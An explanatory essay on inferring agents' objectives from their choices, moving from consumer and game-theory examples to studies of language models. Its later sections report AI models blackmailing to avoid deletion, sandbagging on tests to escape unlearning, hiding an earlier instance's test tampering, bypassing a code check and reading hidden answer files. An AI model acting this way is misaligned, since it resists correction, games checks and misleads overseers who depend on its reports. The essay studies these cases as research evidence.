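Economists test for consistency by looking for contradictions between choices. Suppose the shop's agent spends 10 a week on tea and coffee. In the first week, tea costs 1 a box and coffee costs 2, and the agent buys two boxes of tea and four of coffee. In the second week, the prices are reversed, and it buys four boxes of tea and two of coffee. Each week, it could have bought the other week's combination for 8. If it always values more stock, its first choice implies that it prefers the first combination to the second, and its second choice implies the opposite, so no utility function that always values more stock fits both choices.

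In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that a finite list of purchases fits some utility function that rises with the amounts bought if and only if the list contains no contradictions of this kind, including those that involve longer chains of choices. His work also led to an efficiency score, from 0 to 1, that measures how serious a contradiction is. The two choices here become compatible if we allow that the agent may waste up to a fifth of its budget, so its score is 0.8.

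An agent can fail a consistency test without planning badly. For example, an agent that always aims for profit may choose to sell coffee one week and tea the next because its beliefs about what customers want have correctly changed. Researchers testing a language model therefore have to hold its information fixed. They also have to repeat each question to find out how much of the inconsistency comes from random sampling.

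A pass also means little if one week's budget would never have covered another week's purchase, because then no contradiction is possible and even a random buyer will pass. The researcher can check for this by simulating random buyers and counting how many pass.

If an agent passes a demanding consistency test, some utility function fits its choices, but that function may not be the one the designers intended. An agent that always buys whatever keeps the warehouse tidiest could score perfectly while the shop loses money. Such tests also don't detect some planning errors. The agent that swaps its probabilities chooses consistently, because it makes exactly the choices that a competent agent with a credence of 0.2 would make.

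A pass is more informative when researchers restrict which objectives count, because every policy is optimal for some reward function. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, propose checking whether a policy is close to optimal for many *sparse* reward functions, which give rewards in only a few situations. This would usually exclude a reward function that gives a point for each thing the agent happens to do. They tested the idea only in toy environments, and it also measures whether an agent pursues some simple goal, regardless of who chose that goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that success at a task becomes weaker evidence of alignment as systems become more capable, because a system with a misaligned objective may do what people want when that serves its own ends.

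## Choices that depend on what other players will do

Suppose a shop's AI agent starts selling tea for less than it paid. The agent may be making a mistake, or it may be trying to convince a rival shop that it would win a price war. Whether that works depends on what the rival believes about the agent. An observer who doesn't know what the players believe about each other can therefore easily misjudge whether a choice is good.

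### Repeated elimination

Suppose the agent and its rival each choose one product to promote this week, without knowing the other's choice. The rival gains by promoting the same product as the agent, unless that product is cocoa. The rival's cocoa is so poor that promoting it loses money and sends customers to the agent. The table gives the agent's profit, then the rival's.

| | Rival promotes tea | Rival promotes coffee | Rival promotes cocoa |
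|---|---|---|---|
| Agent promotes tea | 0, 3 | 3, 0 | 1, −1 |
| Agent promotes coffee | 3, 0 | 0, 3 | 1, −1 |
| Agent promotes cocoa | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 5, −1 |

The rival always loses 1 by promoting cocoa and never earns less than 0 by promoting tea. Cocoa is therefore strictly dominated for the rival, so no belief about the agent would justify promoting it. If the agent knows that its rival is rational, it can cross out the last column, where the rival promotes cocoa. The agent then earns exactly 1 by promoting cocoa, but averages 1.5 by tossing a coin between tea and coffee, whichever of those two the rival promotes. This rules out cocoa for the agent too. The elimination stops there, because tea and coffee are each the best choice for either player under some belief about the other.

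The choices that remain after repeated elimination are *rationalizable*. *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior* (Bernheim, 1984) and *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection* (Pearce, 1984) introduced the concept to describe what players might do if they are rational, know that the others are rational, know that the others know this, and so on. *The Many Faces of Rationalizability* (Apt, 2006) points out that definitions differ in details that can matter, but in a two-player game with finitely many choices, repeated elimination gives the standard answer. Esponda and Pouzo's Berk-Nash rationalizability uses a similar procedure for a single agent that learns from the results of its own actions.

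Rationalizable choices can still turn out badly. If both shops promote tea, the agent earns nothing, although promoting coffee would have earned it 3. But it may have expected the rival to promote coffee because it believed the rival expected the agent to promote coffee. As Bernheim argued, rationality alone does not guarantee the correct expectations that a Nash equilibrium requires.

Even a choice that repeated elimination rules out may be subjectively rational. Let $r$ be the agent's credence that the rival will promote cocoa, and suppose the agent thinks the rival is equally likely to promote tea or coffee if it doesn't promote cocoa. Promoting cocoa is then worth $1 + 4r$ to the agent, and promoting either tea or coffee is worth $1.5 - 0.5r$, so cocoa is best if $r$ is above 1/9. An agent that promotes cocoa may therefore be rational but doubt that its rival is competent.

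### Randomised play

If the agent promoted tea every week, the rival would learn to promote tea too. The game's only Nash equilibrium is for each shop to choose between tea and coffee by tossing a coin. Promoting either product then has the same expected value, so the agent's beliefs and objective don't explain why it promoted tea in a particular week.

Randomising can also make an agent seem indifferent to profit. Suppose the agent now earns 6 instead of 3 when it promotes tea and the rival promotes coffee. In the new equilibrium, the agent still promotes tea only half the time, because the rival would exploit any other pattern. But the rival now promotes tea two weeks in three, so the agent expects 6 × 1/3 = 2 from tea and 3 × 2/3 = 2 from coffee.

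An experimenter could change the rival's profits to check whether an agent is randomising strategically or making random errors. If the rival's gain from matching the agent on tea doubles to 6, a strategic agent should cut its promotion of tea to one week in three. An agent whose choices vary only because of random errors has no reason to do this.

### Fighting for a reputation

In 1978 the economist Reinhard Selten described a chain store with branches in twenty towns. In each town in turn, a competitor decides whether to open a shop. If it does, the chain can share the market or start a price war that loses money for both. The chain would gain from a price war only if it scared off later competitors. The textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* explains that the chain will therefore not fight in the last town, where no later competitors remain. Everyone knows this, so fighting in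 the 19th town cannot deter the last competitor, and the chain will not fight there either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier town.

Robert Rosenthal proposed treating such games as ordinary decision problems, in which a player assigns probabilities to what the others will do. Suppose fighting costs the chain 3 now and each later competitor it deters is worth 3. If there are four later competitors and fighting deters each with probability $p$, the expected gain from fighting is

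$$4 \times 3p - 3 = 12p - 3.$$

Fighting therefore pays if $p$ is above 1/4.

In *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (1982), David Kreps and Robert Wilson showed why competitors might reasonably be deterred from entering a chain store's markets. In their model, competitors think there is a small chance that the chain prefers fighting them to giving way. A chain without this preference can then gain by fighting early on, because giving way even once would reveal that it lacks the preference.

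Even a small suspicion that the chain prefers fighting can keep competitors out. Suppose a competitor gains 0.5 by entering if the chain gives way and loses 0.5 if it fights, and keeping a competitor out is worth more to the chain than a fight costs. The last competitor stays out only if it assigns a probability above 1/2 to the chain preferring to fight. The threshold is 1/4 for the competitor before it and halves again with each earlier town, because a chain with more towns ahead has more reason to protect its reputation. If competitors start with a probability of 0.1, the first 17 stay out.

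*Predation and Reputation* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1982) uses a similar idea to explain predatory pricing, or selling at a loss to drive out a rival. Critics had argued that this makes no sense, since the rival knows that the low prices are temporary and any later increase would attract new competitors. In the paper's model, a firm can rationally accept the loss because its reputation for cutting prices discourages others from entering.

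### The last-market test

A chain may also fight because it values fighting for its own sake. Let $w$ be the value it places on a fight and $n$ the number of later competitors. Fighting is then worth

$$w + 3np - 3.$$

With four later competitors, fighting is worth 3 both to a chain with $w = 0$ and $p = 1/2$ and to a chain with $w = 4$ and $p = 1/6$. An observer who sees both chains fight cannot tell them apart.

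If both chains learn that this is the last market, $n = 0$ and their beliefs about deterrence no longer matter. Fighting is then worth −3 to the first chain, which stops, and 1 to the second, which continues.

The test works only if the chain believes this is the last market and that nobody else whose opinion matters to it is watching. It also misses weaker preferences. A chain with $w = 2$ gives way in the last market, even though its liking for fights influenced its choices in earlier ones. And a chain that keeps fighting may be following a habit from training, without having worked out that the fight no longer serves a purpose.

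### Commitments

Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that players can gain by limiting their own options. Suppose the shop's owner publicly signs a contract to pay a penalty of 5 if the shop gives way to a new competitor. If a competitor opens, fighting now costs 3 and giving way costs 5, so the agent fights. Fighting looks like a pointless loss to someone who hasn't heard of the contract.

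Whether it was sensible to sign depends on how likely the contract was to deter the competitor. Suppose the competitor would certainly have opened without it, and the shop would have shared the market for a payoff of 0. With the contract, the shop gains 3 if the competitor stays out, which has probability $d$, and loses 3 otherwise. Signing is worth

$$3d - 3(1-d) = 6d - 3,$$

so it pays when $d$ is above 1/2. A competitor that doesn't know about the contract won't be deterred by it, however binding it is. If the owner had instead programmed the agent so that it could not give way, the agent would have no choice about fighting, and only the owner's decision to program it that way could be rational or irrational.

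Schelling also saw that a reputation for irrationality can help an agent, since an opponent may give way to someone who seems willing to accept any loss. Bluffing doesn't explain erratic behavior that no opponent will find out about, however, because an agent that is only bluffing has no reason to behave that way.

### Misperceived games

Players may also be wrong about what game they are playing. In the 1970s Peter Bennett introduced *hypergames*, which describe a conflict as a set of games, one for each player's view of it. He and Malcolm Dando used the idea to analyse the fall of France in 1940. The French expected an attack through Belgium and had sent many of their best troops to meet it. They had largely discounted a major tank attack through the Ardennes forest, where the Germans broke through. The French plan was much more reasonable in the game they thought they were playing.

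A player can also misjudge what another player wants. Suppose two shops earn 4 each if both keep their prices up and 1 each if both cut them. If only one cuts, it earns 3 and the other earns nothing. A shop with credence $h$ that the other will keep its prices up expects to earn $4h$ by keeping its own up and $3h + (1-h)$ by cutting them. It should keep its prices up if $h$ is above 1/2.

Suppose that each shop wrongly thinks the other would earn 5 by cutting alone. Cutting then seems the other shop's best choice whatever happens, so each shop expects a cut and cuts its own prices in response. Both earn 1 instead of 4, and each takes the other's cut as proof that its belief was right. Robert Jervis described similar spirals between states in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), in which each side mistakes the other's defensive measures for aggression.

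An observer who sees only the price cuts can't tell whether the shops wanted to undercut each other or only feared being undercut. To find out, the experimenter could have one shop publicly commit to keeping its prices up for a month. The other shop will then raise its prices if it had cut them only out of fear, but will keep them low if it would earn 5 by cutting alone.

### Language models in repeated games

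In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 and four other models play 1,224 ten-round games against one another. In each round, both players chose one of two options at the same time, knowing the payoffs and the history of play. The researchers then studied two of the games more closely by pairing the models with simple programs.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players earn 8 if they cooperate and 5 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 10 and the other earns nothing. When a partner defected in the first round and cooperated from then on, GPT-4 never cooperated again. Against a partner that always cooperates, defecting earns 10 per round instead of 8, even if it seems unforgiving. When the researchers told GPT-4 in advance how the partner would play, it defected in every round, so it didn't need a mistaken belief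 about its partner to defect. Its choice looks bad only if the goal is the highest joint score, which is 16 per round if both cooperate and 10 if one defects.

GPT-4 started cooperating again after the researchers told it that other players sometimes make mistakes. It may have concluded that its partner had defected by mistake and that cooperation could resume, or it may have taken the remark as a hint to forgive.

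Akata and colleagues also found that GPT-4 did not change its behaviour in the final round or when they varied the chance of further rounds, and suggested that it might not plan ahead. The final-round result is weak evidence for this when GPT-4 was already defecting, since defecting is also the best choice in the last round. The lack of response to the chance of further rounds is better evidence, because cooperating can be the better choice if the game is likely to continue.

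Poor reasoning better explains GPT-4's play in the other game, the Battle of the Sexes. Players earn nothing unless they choose the same option. One option gives GPT-4 10 points and its partner 7, and the other reverses these scores. The partner alternated between the options, starting with GPT-4's favourite. GPT-4 chose its favourite every time, so it scored 50 points when it could have scored 85.

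The agent could recognise its partner's pattern when asked. When it had to predict its partner's moves as well as play, its predictions were right from round 5 onwards. When it only observed the game, they were right from round 3. Its choices also responded to the payoffs, since it switched to the other option when the researchers made that option more valuable to it, but it still didn't alternate.

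GPT-4 might have refused to match its partner in the earlier rounds to make the partner give in, but this doesn't explain its refusals in the later rounds. In round 6, GPT-4 would have earned 7 more points by matching its partner. Even if refusing had made the partner choose GPT-4's favourite for the rest of the game, GPT-4 would have gained only 6 extra points, 3 in round 8 and 3 in round 10.

When the researchers asked GPT-4 to predict its partner's move before choosing its own, it began alternating in round 5. This suggests that it had been failing to use information it could work out, but it may never have made a prediction in the original game, where it had to answer with a single token. *Position* (2024), a critique of how researchers test models' understanding of other minds, measures prediction and action separately. One of its prompts gives a model its own earlier prediction and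 asks for the best response, so a missing prediction cannot explain a bad choice.

Akata and colleagues also had 195 people play both games against GPT-4. In the Battle of the Sexes, people coordinated more often and scored higher against the version that predicted their move before choosing its own. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation rose slightly, but people's scores did not differ significantly. GPT-4 is several generations old, and newer models may not have the same weakness.

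In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado compared models with and without explicit reasoning in six games of cooperation and punishment. The reasoning models cooperated less, and groups with more of them earned less overall. Poor reasoning probably doesn't explain why they cooperated less, since each player could gain by contributing less.

A model may also have an objective other than maximizing its points in the game. In *Strategic behavior of large language models and the role of game structure*, GPT-4 played a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma described as an interaction between friends. It wrote that there would be no later rounds but still cooperated, citing mutual benefit and shared values. Building a reputation within the game therefore could not explain its choice. It may have valued the friendship in the story, or it may have been playing the part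 of a good friend.

### Simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next action, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Neither saw the other's choice until both had decided.

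The models could choose from 30 actions. They saw only descriptions of these, but Payne gave each a hidden number, from −95 for complete surrender to 1000 for all-out nuclear war. All-out conventional war was 100, and the first use of a nuclear weapon was 450. The side that escalated further generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game.

Because the models recorded their predictions before they acted, Payne could compare what they said they expected with what happened.

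| Model | Average size of error | Average amount by which the opponent exceeded the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | −6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | 43 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | −55 |

GPT-5.2 tended to expect too little aggression and Gemini too much. The size of their errors is harder to interpret because the steps on the scale are unequal. An error of 85 points could be the difference between a diplomatic protest and a full-scale conventional attack, but it is smaller than the gap between the two highest nuclear threats.

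### GPT-5.2's restraint and escalation

Against other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline but won six of eight with one. It used nuclear weapons in 17% of all its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne suggests that training had made it reluctant to escalate and that only extreme pressure could overcome this reluctance.

One stable objective could produce both kinds of behaviour. Suppose using nuclear weapons has a utility of −10 and defeat has a utility of −20. Early in the game, the model has a 40% chance of defeat if it holds back and a 10% chance if it launches a nuclear strike. Holding back has an expected utility of −8 and striking has an expected utility of −10 − 2 = −12, so the model holds back. If the model is behind on the last turn, holding back means certain defeat, with a utility of −20. A strike that leaves a 30% chance of defeat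 has an expected utility of −10 − 6 = −16, so the model strikes.

A different objective from the one Payne assumed explains GPT-5.2's restraint better than poor reasoning does, although the model also underestimated its opponents. In one game, it refused to "initiate a nuclear spiral when conventional responses remain available". In another, when it was behind on the last turn, it justified a nuclear strike by writing that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat".

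The experiment cannot isolate the effect of the deadline, as Payne acknowledges, because the games with deadlines also used different stories from the games without them. In one, survival required "decisive nuclear action", and in another, defeat would destroy the regime and "all options must be considered". This wording may have changed what the models were trying to achieve, or the models may have treated it as instructions. To isolate the deadline's effect, an experimenter would have to run the same story with and without a deadline.

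### Misread opponents

GPT-5.2's opponents seem to have lost some of the games with deadlines because they misjudged what it would do. In one 12-turn game, Claude was close to victory on turn 11 and wrote that GPT-5.2's resolve "may be cracking". Claude expected GPT-5.2 to conduct a nuclear test as a show of force, but GPT-5.2 threatened to attack Claude's cities and won. In another game, Gemini expected a conventional attack on turn 19 of 20, having seen GPT-5.2 repeatedly do less than it announced. GPT-5.2 instead chose several nuclear strikes.

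Both opponents knew about the deadline, so they had reason to doubt that GPT-5.2's earlier restraint would continue. Their beliefs were false, and poor reasoning may have contributed. In a third game, Gemini noticed that GPT-5.2's empty threats might hide a real attack, but predicted only another threat. Payne goes too far in criticising this, because the models had to predict a single action. If Gemini thought a threat was 70% likely and an attack 30% likely, it was correct to predict a threat. Payne recorded the models' confidence only as high, medium or low, so we can't calculate whether their actions were best given their beliefs.

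GPT-5.2 also had to interpret an apparently irrational opponent. When Claude repeatedly escalated further than it had announced, GPT-5.2 attributed this to "poor self-calibration". Payne thinks Claude was deliberately building trust with honest announcements at low levels of conflict and exploiting that trust at higher levels. Claude's record fits this account, since it matched its announcements 84% of the time at low levels but exceeded them 70% of the time at middle levels and 60% at high levels.

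The evidence that Claude planned this is weaker. Payne says that Claude explicitly acknowledged the strategy, but in the quoted passage, Claude says only that it is escalating beyond what it expects its opponent to do because its own position is catastrophic. It doesn't mention its announcement or any plan to mislead. Claude may have announced one thing and then decided that its position required another.

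Gemini described its unpredictability as "a tool, not just a trait", which sounds like the reputation for irrationality that Schelling discussed. But its prompt had described its character as an unpredictable leader who kept adversaries guessing. When Claude played the same leader, it also wrote that its unpredictable reputation would help. Payne replies that each model played both leaders and kept its own style, which is evidence that the role did not determine everything. Gemini's actions matched its announcements only half the time, compared with 72% for Claude and 75% for GPT-5.2, but the lower rate could reflect strategy, role-play or inconsistent planning.

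Some of the most extreme actions were accidents. The simulation occasionally replaced a model's chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only that model was told that this was an accident. GPT-5.2 launched an all-out nuclear war twice, and both times the simulation had replaced a lesser action that it chose. Its opponents saw only the launch, so they could reasonably have concluded that it had intended to destroy their cities.

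No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing. Payne suggests that training may have made the models unable to give in, or that they thought any concession would ruin their reputation. A simpler explanation is that, under the game's rules, the side that escalated less usually lost territory, so a model that had worked this out would have seen little to gain from conceding. A version of the game in which mutual concessions left both sides better off would show whether the models were responding to the rules or were unwilling to concede at all.

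## Experiments that test why an agent acted

Two of the shop's agents decline the same order, one because it puts the chance of high demand at only 0.25 and the other because it counts losses ten times as heavily as gains. To find out which is which, the owner can give both agents a forecast that they trust and that puts the chance at 0.8. The misinformed agent will now place the order, but the loss-averse agent will still decline because it already believed the chance was 0.8.

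Proof that demand will be high would not help the owner tell the two agents apart. Both would value the order at 200 and place it, because the loss-averse agent would no longer face a possible loss. An owner who tried only this test would see the refusals stop and might wrongly conclude that his agent had been misinformed. A counterfactual test separates two explanations only if it changes the behaviour that one predicts but not the behaviour that the other predicts.

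The forecast can also mislead the owner, since a misinformed agent that distrusts it will keep declining and look loss-averse. He can check the result by changing the payoffs. If high demand would gain 280, the misinformed agent values the order at 0.25 × 280 − 0.75 × 100 = −5 and still declines, while the loss-averse agent values it at 0.8 × 280 − 0.2 × 1000 = 24 and places it. But whether this check works depends on how heavily the loss-averse agent weights losses. If the weight were 12, both agents would start ordering once the gain passed 300, so changing the gain would not show the owner which kind of agent he has.

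### How far one result shifts the odds

An experimenter rarely knows exactly how a language model would behave under each explanation of its actions. Suppose a model misbehaves either because it is confused about what the user wants or because it has a misaligned objective. Suppose also that clarifying the prompt would stop the misbehaviour with probability 0.9 if the model is confused and 0.4 if its objective is misaligned. The second probability is well above zero because a clear order can outweigh a competing drive, as may have happened in the shutdown experiments.

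If the two explanations were equally likely at first and the misbehaviour stops, the probability that the model was confused is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.4} \approx 0.69.$$

So even if the misbehaviour disappears, the experimenter should be only about 69% confident that the agent was confused. The opposite result would be more informative, because if the misbehaviour continues, the probability of a misaligned objective rises to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.1), or about 86%.

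A second successful test with the same figures would raise the probability of confusion to about 84%, provided the two tests are independent. Rewording the same clarification would add much less, because a model that followed the first version for some reason other than confusion would probably follow the second for that reason too.

### The model-forensics protocol

*Model forensics* is the investigation of why a model took a worrying action. The conference paper *Model Incrimination* describes a two-step protocol. Investigators first read the model's chain of thought to form hypotheses about what drove the action. They then change the prompt or the environment to see whether the behaviour changes as each hypothesis predicts. Since nobody knows the true cause, investigators look for agreement between independent experiments.

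Aditya Singh, Gerson Kroiz and colleagues describe a similar approach in a post on the Alignment Forum. They found that editing the prompt or environment was by far the most effective way to check a hypothesis, but they rarely got an edit right the first time. The model often interpreted the change differently than they intended, so they had to read the new runs and try again.

*Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, a 2026 position paper, recommends listing two to five other explanations for the behaviour, such as role-play, confusion or following instructions. It also recommends running each prompt several times and reporting how much the results vary.

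### A model that avoided work

*Model Incrimination* describes a case in which Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from Moonshot, had to install an automatic check on a software library and then save a small file. The library already contained many errors that the check would reject. To save the file, the model had to either fix the errors or violate its instructions by bypassing the check. It bypassed the check in 13% of runs.

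The chain of thought often included remarks that fixing the errors would be a lot of work. It also included claims that the model's own approach was more proper than the user's. These passages suggested two hypotheses: the model was avoiding work, or it believed it should leave the errors alone.

When the researchers reduced the number of errors, the rate of workarounds fell steadily, as expected if the model was avoiding work. When asked about the situation as an outsider, the model never said that the errors should stay, although it should sometimes have said so if it believed this. Both results favour the first hypothesis, but a model that doubted whether it could fix so many errors would also use fewer workarounds when there were fewer errors. An experimenter could test this explanation by giving the model a long list of easy repairs, which would remove the doubt but not the work.

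It is harder to tell whether Kimi knew that its workarounds were violations. The researchers let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would see. A model that knew it had done wrong and wanted to hide it should have chosen the narrow review more often after a workaround, but Kimi did not.

Kimi may not have known that the user would object. Or it may have known but been unwilling to hide the workaround, misunderstood the options or suspected a test. Suppose Kimi was equally likely to know or not know, and that a model that knew would hide the workaround half the time, while one that didn't know never would. The lack of concealment then raises the probability that Kimi didn't know from 50% to 67%. *Model Incrimination* accordingly expresses limited confidence on this point.

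### A disclosure with several causes

Singh and colleagues asked Kimi K2.5, a later model from the same developer, to make a company's email to investors as compelling as possible. In the company's files, the model found a legal review revealing that the main client used the company's product to surveil an ethnic minority in Myanmar. In 65% of runs, the model disclosed its concerns in the email, which its user might have thought foolish.

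The researchers changed the scenario in various ways to find out why.

| Change to the scenario | Runs with disclosure |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| The legal review contains nothing troubling | 0% |
| The ethically troubling content is gone | 35% |
| The prompt no longer mentions an automated workflow | 51% |
| The legal review states that investors face no risk | 54% |
| Disclosure would probably ruin the company | 57% |
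| Several of the main factors are gone at once | About 3% |

Removing the ethical content had the largest effect of any single change, so Singh and colleagues concluded that ethical concern was the main motive. But this edit replaced surveillance of people with surveillance of vehicles, which probably also made the news less damaging for investors, so the 30-point drop may overstate the effect of ethics.

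The results for different recipients suggest that the model was also trying to protect the recipient. It disclosed its concerns in 88% of emails to the company's board, 65% to new investors and 56% to a possible acquirer, but only 29% to a reporter, 23% to a regulator and 11% to landlords. An agent that mainly wanted to stop the surveillance should have been at least as willing to tell the regulator as the acquirer.

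A goal of warning people about to stake money on the company could explain both the pattern across recipients and part of the effect of the ethical content. But telling the model that investors faced no risk lowered disclosure by only 11 percentage points. The model may not have believed this, or ethical concern may have been enough by itself to prompt disclosure.

Some causes had a detectable effect only after the researchers removed others. In the original scenario, moving the client from Myanmar to Sweden lowered disclosure from 65% to 59%, a difference that was not statistically significant. After the researchers removed several other factors, including a hint that the company was misleading its investors, the same change lowered disclosure from 19% to 3%. Similarly, when the shop agent had both a wrong sales file and a spending cap, removing either one alone made no difference.

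The model's own explanations varied with how the researchers asked for them. When it had to justify each edit to the email, it cited protecting investors in every run and ethics in 84% of runs. When it had to rank its motives, it most often put human rights first. The ranking better fits the effect of removing the ethical content, but without the edits the researchers would have had no good reason to prefer the ranking to the justifications.

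### A prompt line that encouraged blackmail

In another experiment, Claude Opus 4.1 faced deletion in an invented scenario and blackmailed a person in 86% of runs. The prompt included an instruction to consider what its situation meant for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. When Hopman and colleagues removed this instruction, the rate fell to 18%.

The model may have read the line as a hint that it should defend its goals. Or it may have had an objective of its own that deletion would frustrate, and the line made it think about that threat. Removing the line would reduce blackmail in either case. But in the second case, something else could draw the model's attention to the threat in real use, so the lower rate would be less reassuring.

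To separate these possibilities, an experimenter could describe the threat prominently without mentioning the model's goals. A model that needed only a reminder should still blackmail someone, while one that was acting on the hint should do so less often. Macar and colleagues found that sentences about self-preservation in the reasoning had a negligible effect on the blackmail rate, which is some evidence against a drive to survive. But such a drive could influence a model other than through those sentences.

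### Trust in an earlier instance or consistency with it

An experiment with DeepSeek R1 comes closer to separating a belief from an objective. Singh and colleagues gave the model a simple maths test and asked it to report anything suspicious. It found a note in its files from an earlier instance of itself, which had made the test too easy to prevent anyone from accurately assessing models for use in autonomous weapons. R1 concealed the tampering in 46.9% of runs, but in only 7.4% when the note came from a whistleblowing developer instead. The same change reduced other models' concealment rates by at most half.

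The researchers first ruled out the possibility that R1 thought the note was not part of what it had to report. When the earlier instance had tampered with the test for fun, R1 concealed this in only 1 of 86 runs, so it evidently understood the question.

R1 may have wanted to act consistently with the earlier instance, or it may have found the earlier instance's note more believable. If belief explained the sixfold drop in concealment, R1 should have expressed more doubt about the developer's note. It expressed doubt in 16.6% of runs with that note and 12.2% with the earlier instance's note, a difference too small to explain so large a drop. This assumes that the doubts R1 wrote down roughly reflect how much it believed each note.

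The researchers then looked for the influence of consistency in R1's reasoning. Whenever R1 wrote a sentence about the earlier instance's identity, they regenerated it until it no longer mentioned that identity. Concealment fell from 46.9% to 33.0%, so those sentences had some effect but did not account for most of the behaviour. Concealment also fell considerably when the researchers deleted a line in which the earlier instance hoped that R1 would understand. If R1 had an objective to be consistent, that objective depended heavily on this line.

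### The dispute over deliberate underperformance

Some models deliberately do badly on a test, which researchers call *sandbagging*. Singh and colleagues gave models a maths test with documentation warning that any model scoring above 50% would not be deployed and that its developers would make it unlearn arithmetic. R1 underperformed in 60.5% of runs and OpenAI's o3 in 31.6%. An obvious explanation is that the models underperformed to avoid these consequences.

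R1's chain of thought suggested another explanation for the underperformance, which was confusion about what the user wanted. In one run, its reasoning kept returning to whether it was supposed to score well or stay below the threshold, and concluded that the user wanted it in use, so it had to get at least five of the ten answers wrong. The researchers therefore tried to clear up the confusion without telling the models to do their best. In one version, they deleted a sentence about finding out whether the model was ready for use, expanded the documentation and marked the section on consequences as meant only for developers. In another, they moved the consequences to a record of deleted text, with a comment that the policy still applied but the model should not see it during the test. Combined interventions reduced underperformance to 4.2% in R1 and 0% in o3, and the researchers concluded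 that confusion fully explained it.

*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* had tested o3 in a similar scenario, and one of its authors objected. In those tests, o3 underperformed when a high score would keep it from being used or make it lose abilities, but not when a high score had consequences unrelated to the model. A model that was merely confused by a threshold should have underperformed in both cases.

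Singh and colleagues replied that the prompt included a sentence about finding out whether the model could be deployed. Only a consequence about deployment would conflict with that sentence, so confusion could still explain the difference. The critic then produced results from prompts without the sentence, with 200 runs for each variation. On many of these prompts, o3 still underperformed to avoid losing abilities or being kept from deployment, but it did not underperform significantly on any of them when the consequence was unrelated. Singh and colleagues accepted that this answered their objection and said they regretted wording their conclusion about o3 so strongly.

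The two sides still disagreed about what the successful clarifications showed. The critic argued, much as Palisade had about the shutdown experiments, that some combination of edits will stop almost any misbehaviour. Singh and colleagues replied that they had designed their edits to remove R1's confusion, then applied them unchanged to o3, rather than searching for edits that worked.

That deals with the charge of searching, but, as in the shutdown experiments, a successful clarification doesn't prove that the model was confused. A comment that the model should not see the threshold tells it that the user doesn't want it to underperform, but might also make a model that wants to avoid the consequences more worried about being caught. Varying the consequences gives better evidence because it changes what the model has to gain from underperforming.

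Confusion remains a good explanation for R1's behaviour, since its readable reasoning is consistent with the effects of the edits. For o3, whose full reasoning the researchers could not read, the evidence suggests that a wish to avoid the consequences was at least part of the cause. The critic's paper had claimed only this, not that o3 wanted to preserve itself. Both models date from 2025, and both results are weak evidence of how later models would behave.

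### What a model writes and what drives it

The explanation for R1 relies partly on its chain of thought, which can leave out the real cause of an answer. In *Believe it or Not*, Singhal and Kumar trained a small Gemma model to use hints hidden in multiple-choice questions. The model never mentioned a hint in its reasoning, so someone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that it had worked out the answers itself. Removing the hints cut its accuracy from 98% to 38%, which showed that it had relied on them.

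Asking a model about its choice afterwards also has problems. In another scenario from Singh and colleagues, Kimi K2 Thinking had to find a secret number using feedback that was wrong 30% of the time. The source code showed which file held the number, and the model read that file in 76.8% of runs. When the researchers asked about this at the end of its run, the model called reading the file legitimate about 80% of the time, but it never called the same behaviour legitimate when they presented it as somebody else's.

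The model might have believed at the time that reading the file was allowed, or it might have rationalised its choice afterwards, and neither of its answers shows which. The result also weakens part of the argument about its workarounds in the coding task. Kimi never defended leaving the errors alone when asked as an outsider, but it might have judged differently during the run.

More recent models also give answers that conflict with their actions. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran a real incident in simulation and added evidence that the model's target was a real person. With that evidence, Anthropic's Mythos 5 more often said, when asked, that an attack would do harm, but it attacked just as often.

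A model may also misbehave without thinking the situation through. *AM-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for misbehaviour by agents, grades whether a model's reasoning shows that it understood the scenario and its consequences and whether it justified its action. When GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash misbehaved, their reasoning more often met these criteria partly than fully. The models may not have recognised that anyone would object, which would make the act a mistake, or they may have recognised it without writing it down.

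*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) relies less on what the agent writes. It places an agent in a simple grid world where the best action is always known, estimates the agent's preferences and its beliefs about its surroundings, and finds that its actions sometimes do not follow from them. Without this check, an experimenter could mistake such a planning failure for a strange objective. The method is much harder to apply where nobody knows the best action.

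### Predicting the effect of an edit

A good explanation of a model's behaviour should help predict what the model will do when something changes. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) introduces CHIVE, a system that tests explanations this way on a large scale. CHIVE samples 30 responses to each prompt and looks for unexpected behaviour. An AI agent then runs 5 to 15 experiments, editing the prompt in each one and measuring how often the behaviour still occurs. Finally, another model judges how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

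In one case, a Gemma model made a coding error in a function for generating random numbers. The proposed explanation was that the function's parameter names had misled the model, which implies that renaming them should prevent the error. The researchers judged predictions only by the measured effects of the edits, without assuming that such explanations were true.

They then tested whether looking inside a model helps to predict these effects. Claude Opus 4.8 read a transcript and estimated the probability that a given edit would change the behaviour. In some conditions, it could also use one of three tools that interpret the model's internal signals. None of the tools improved its predictions. Their output usually described the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, which the transcript already showed, but it almost never indicated whether the feature had caused the behaviour.

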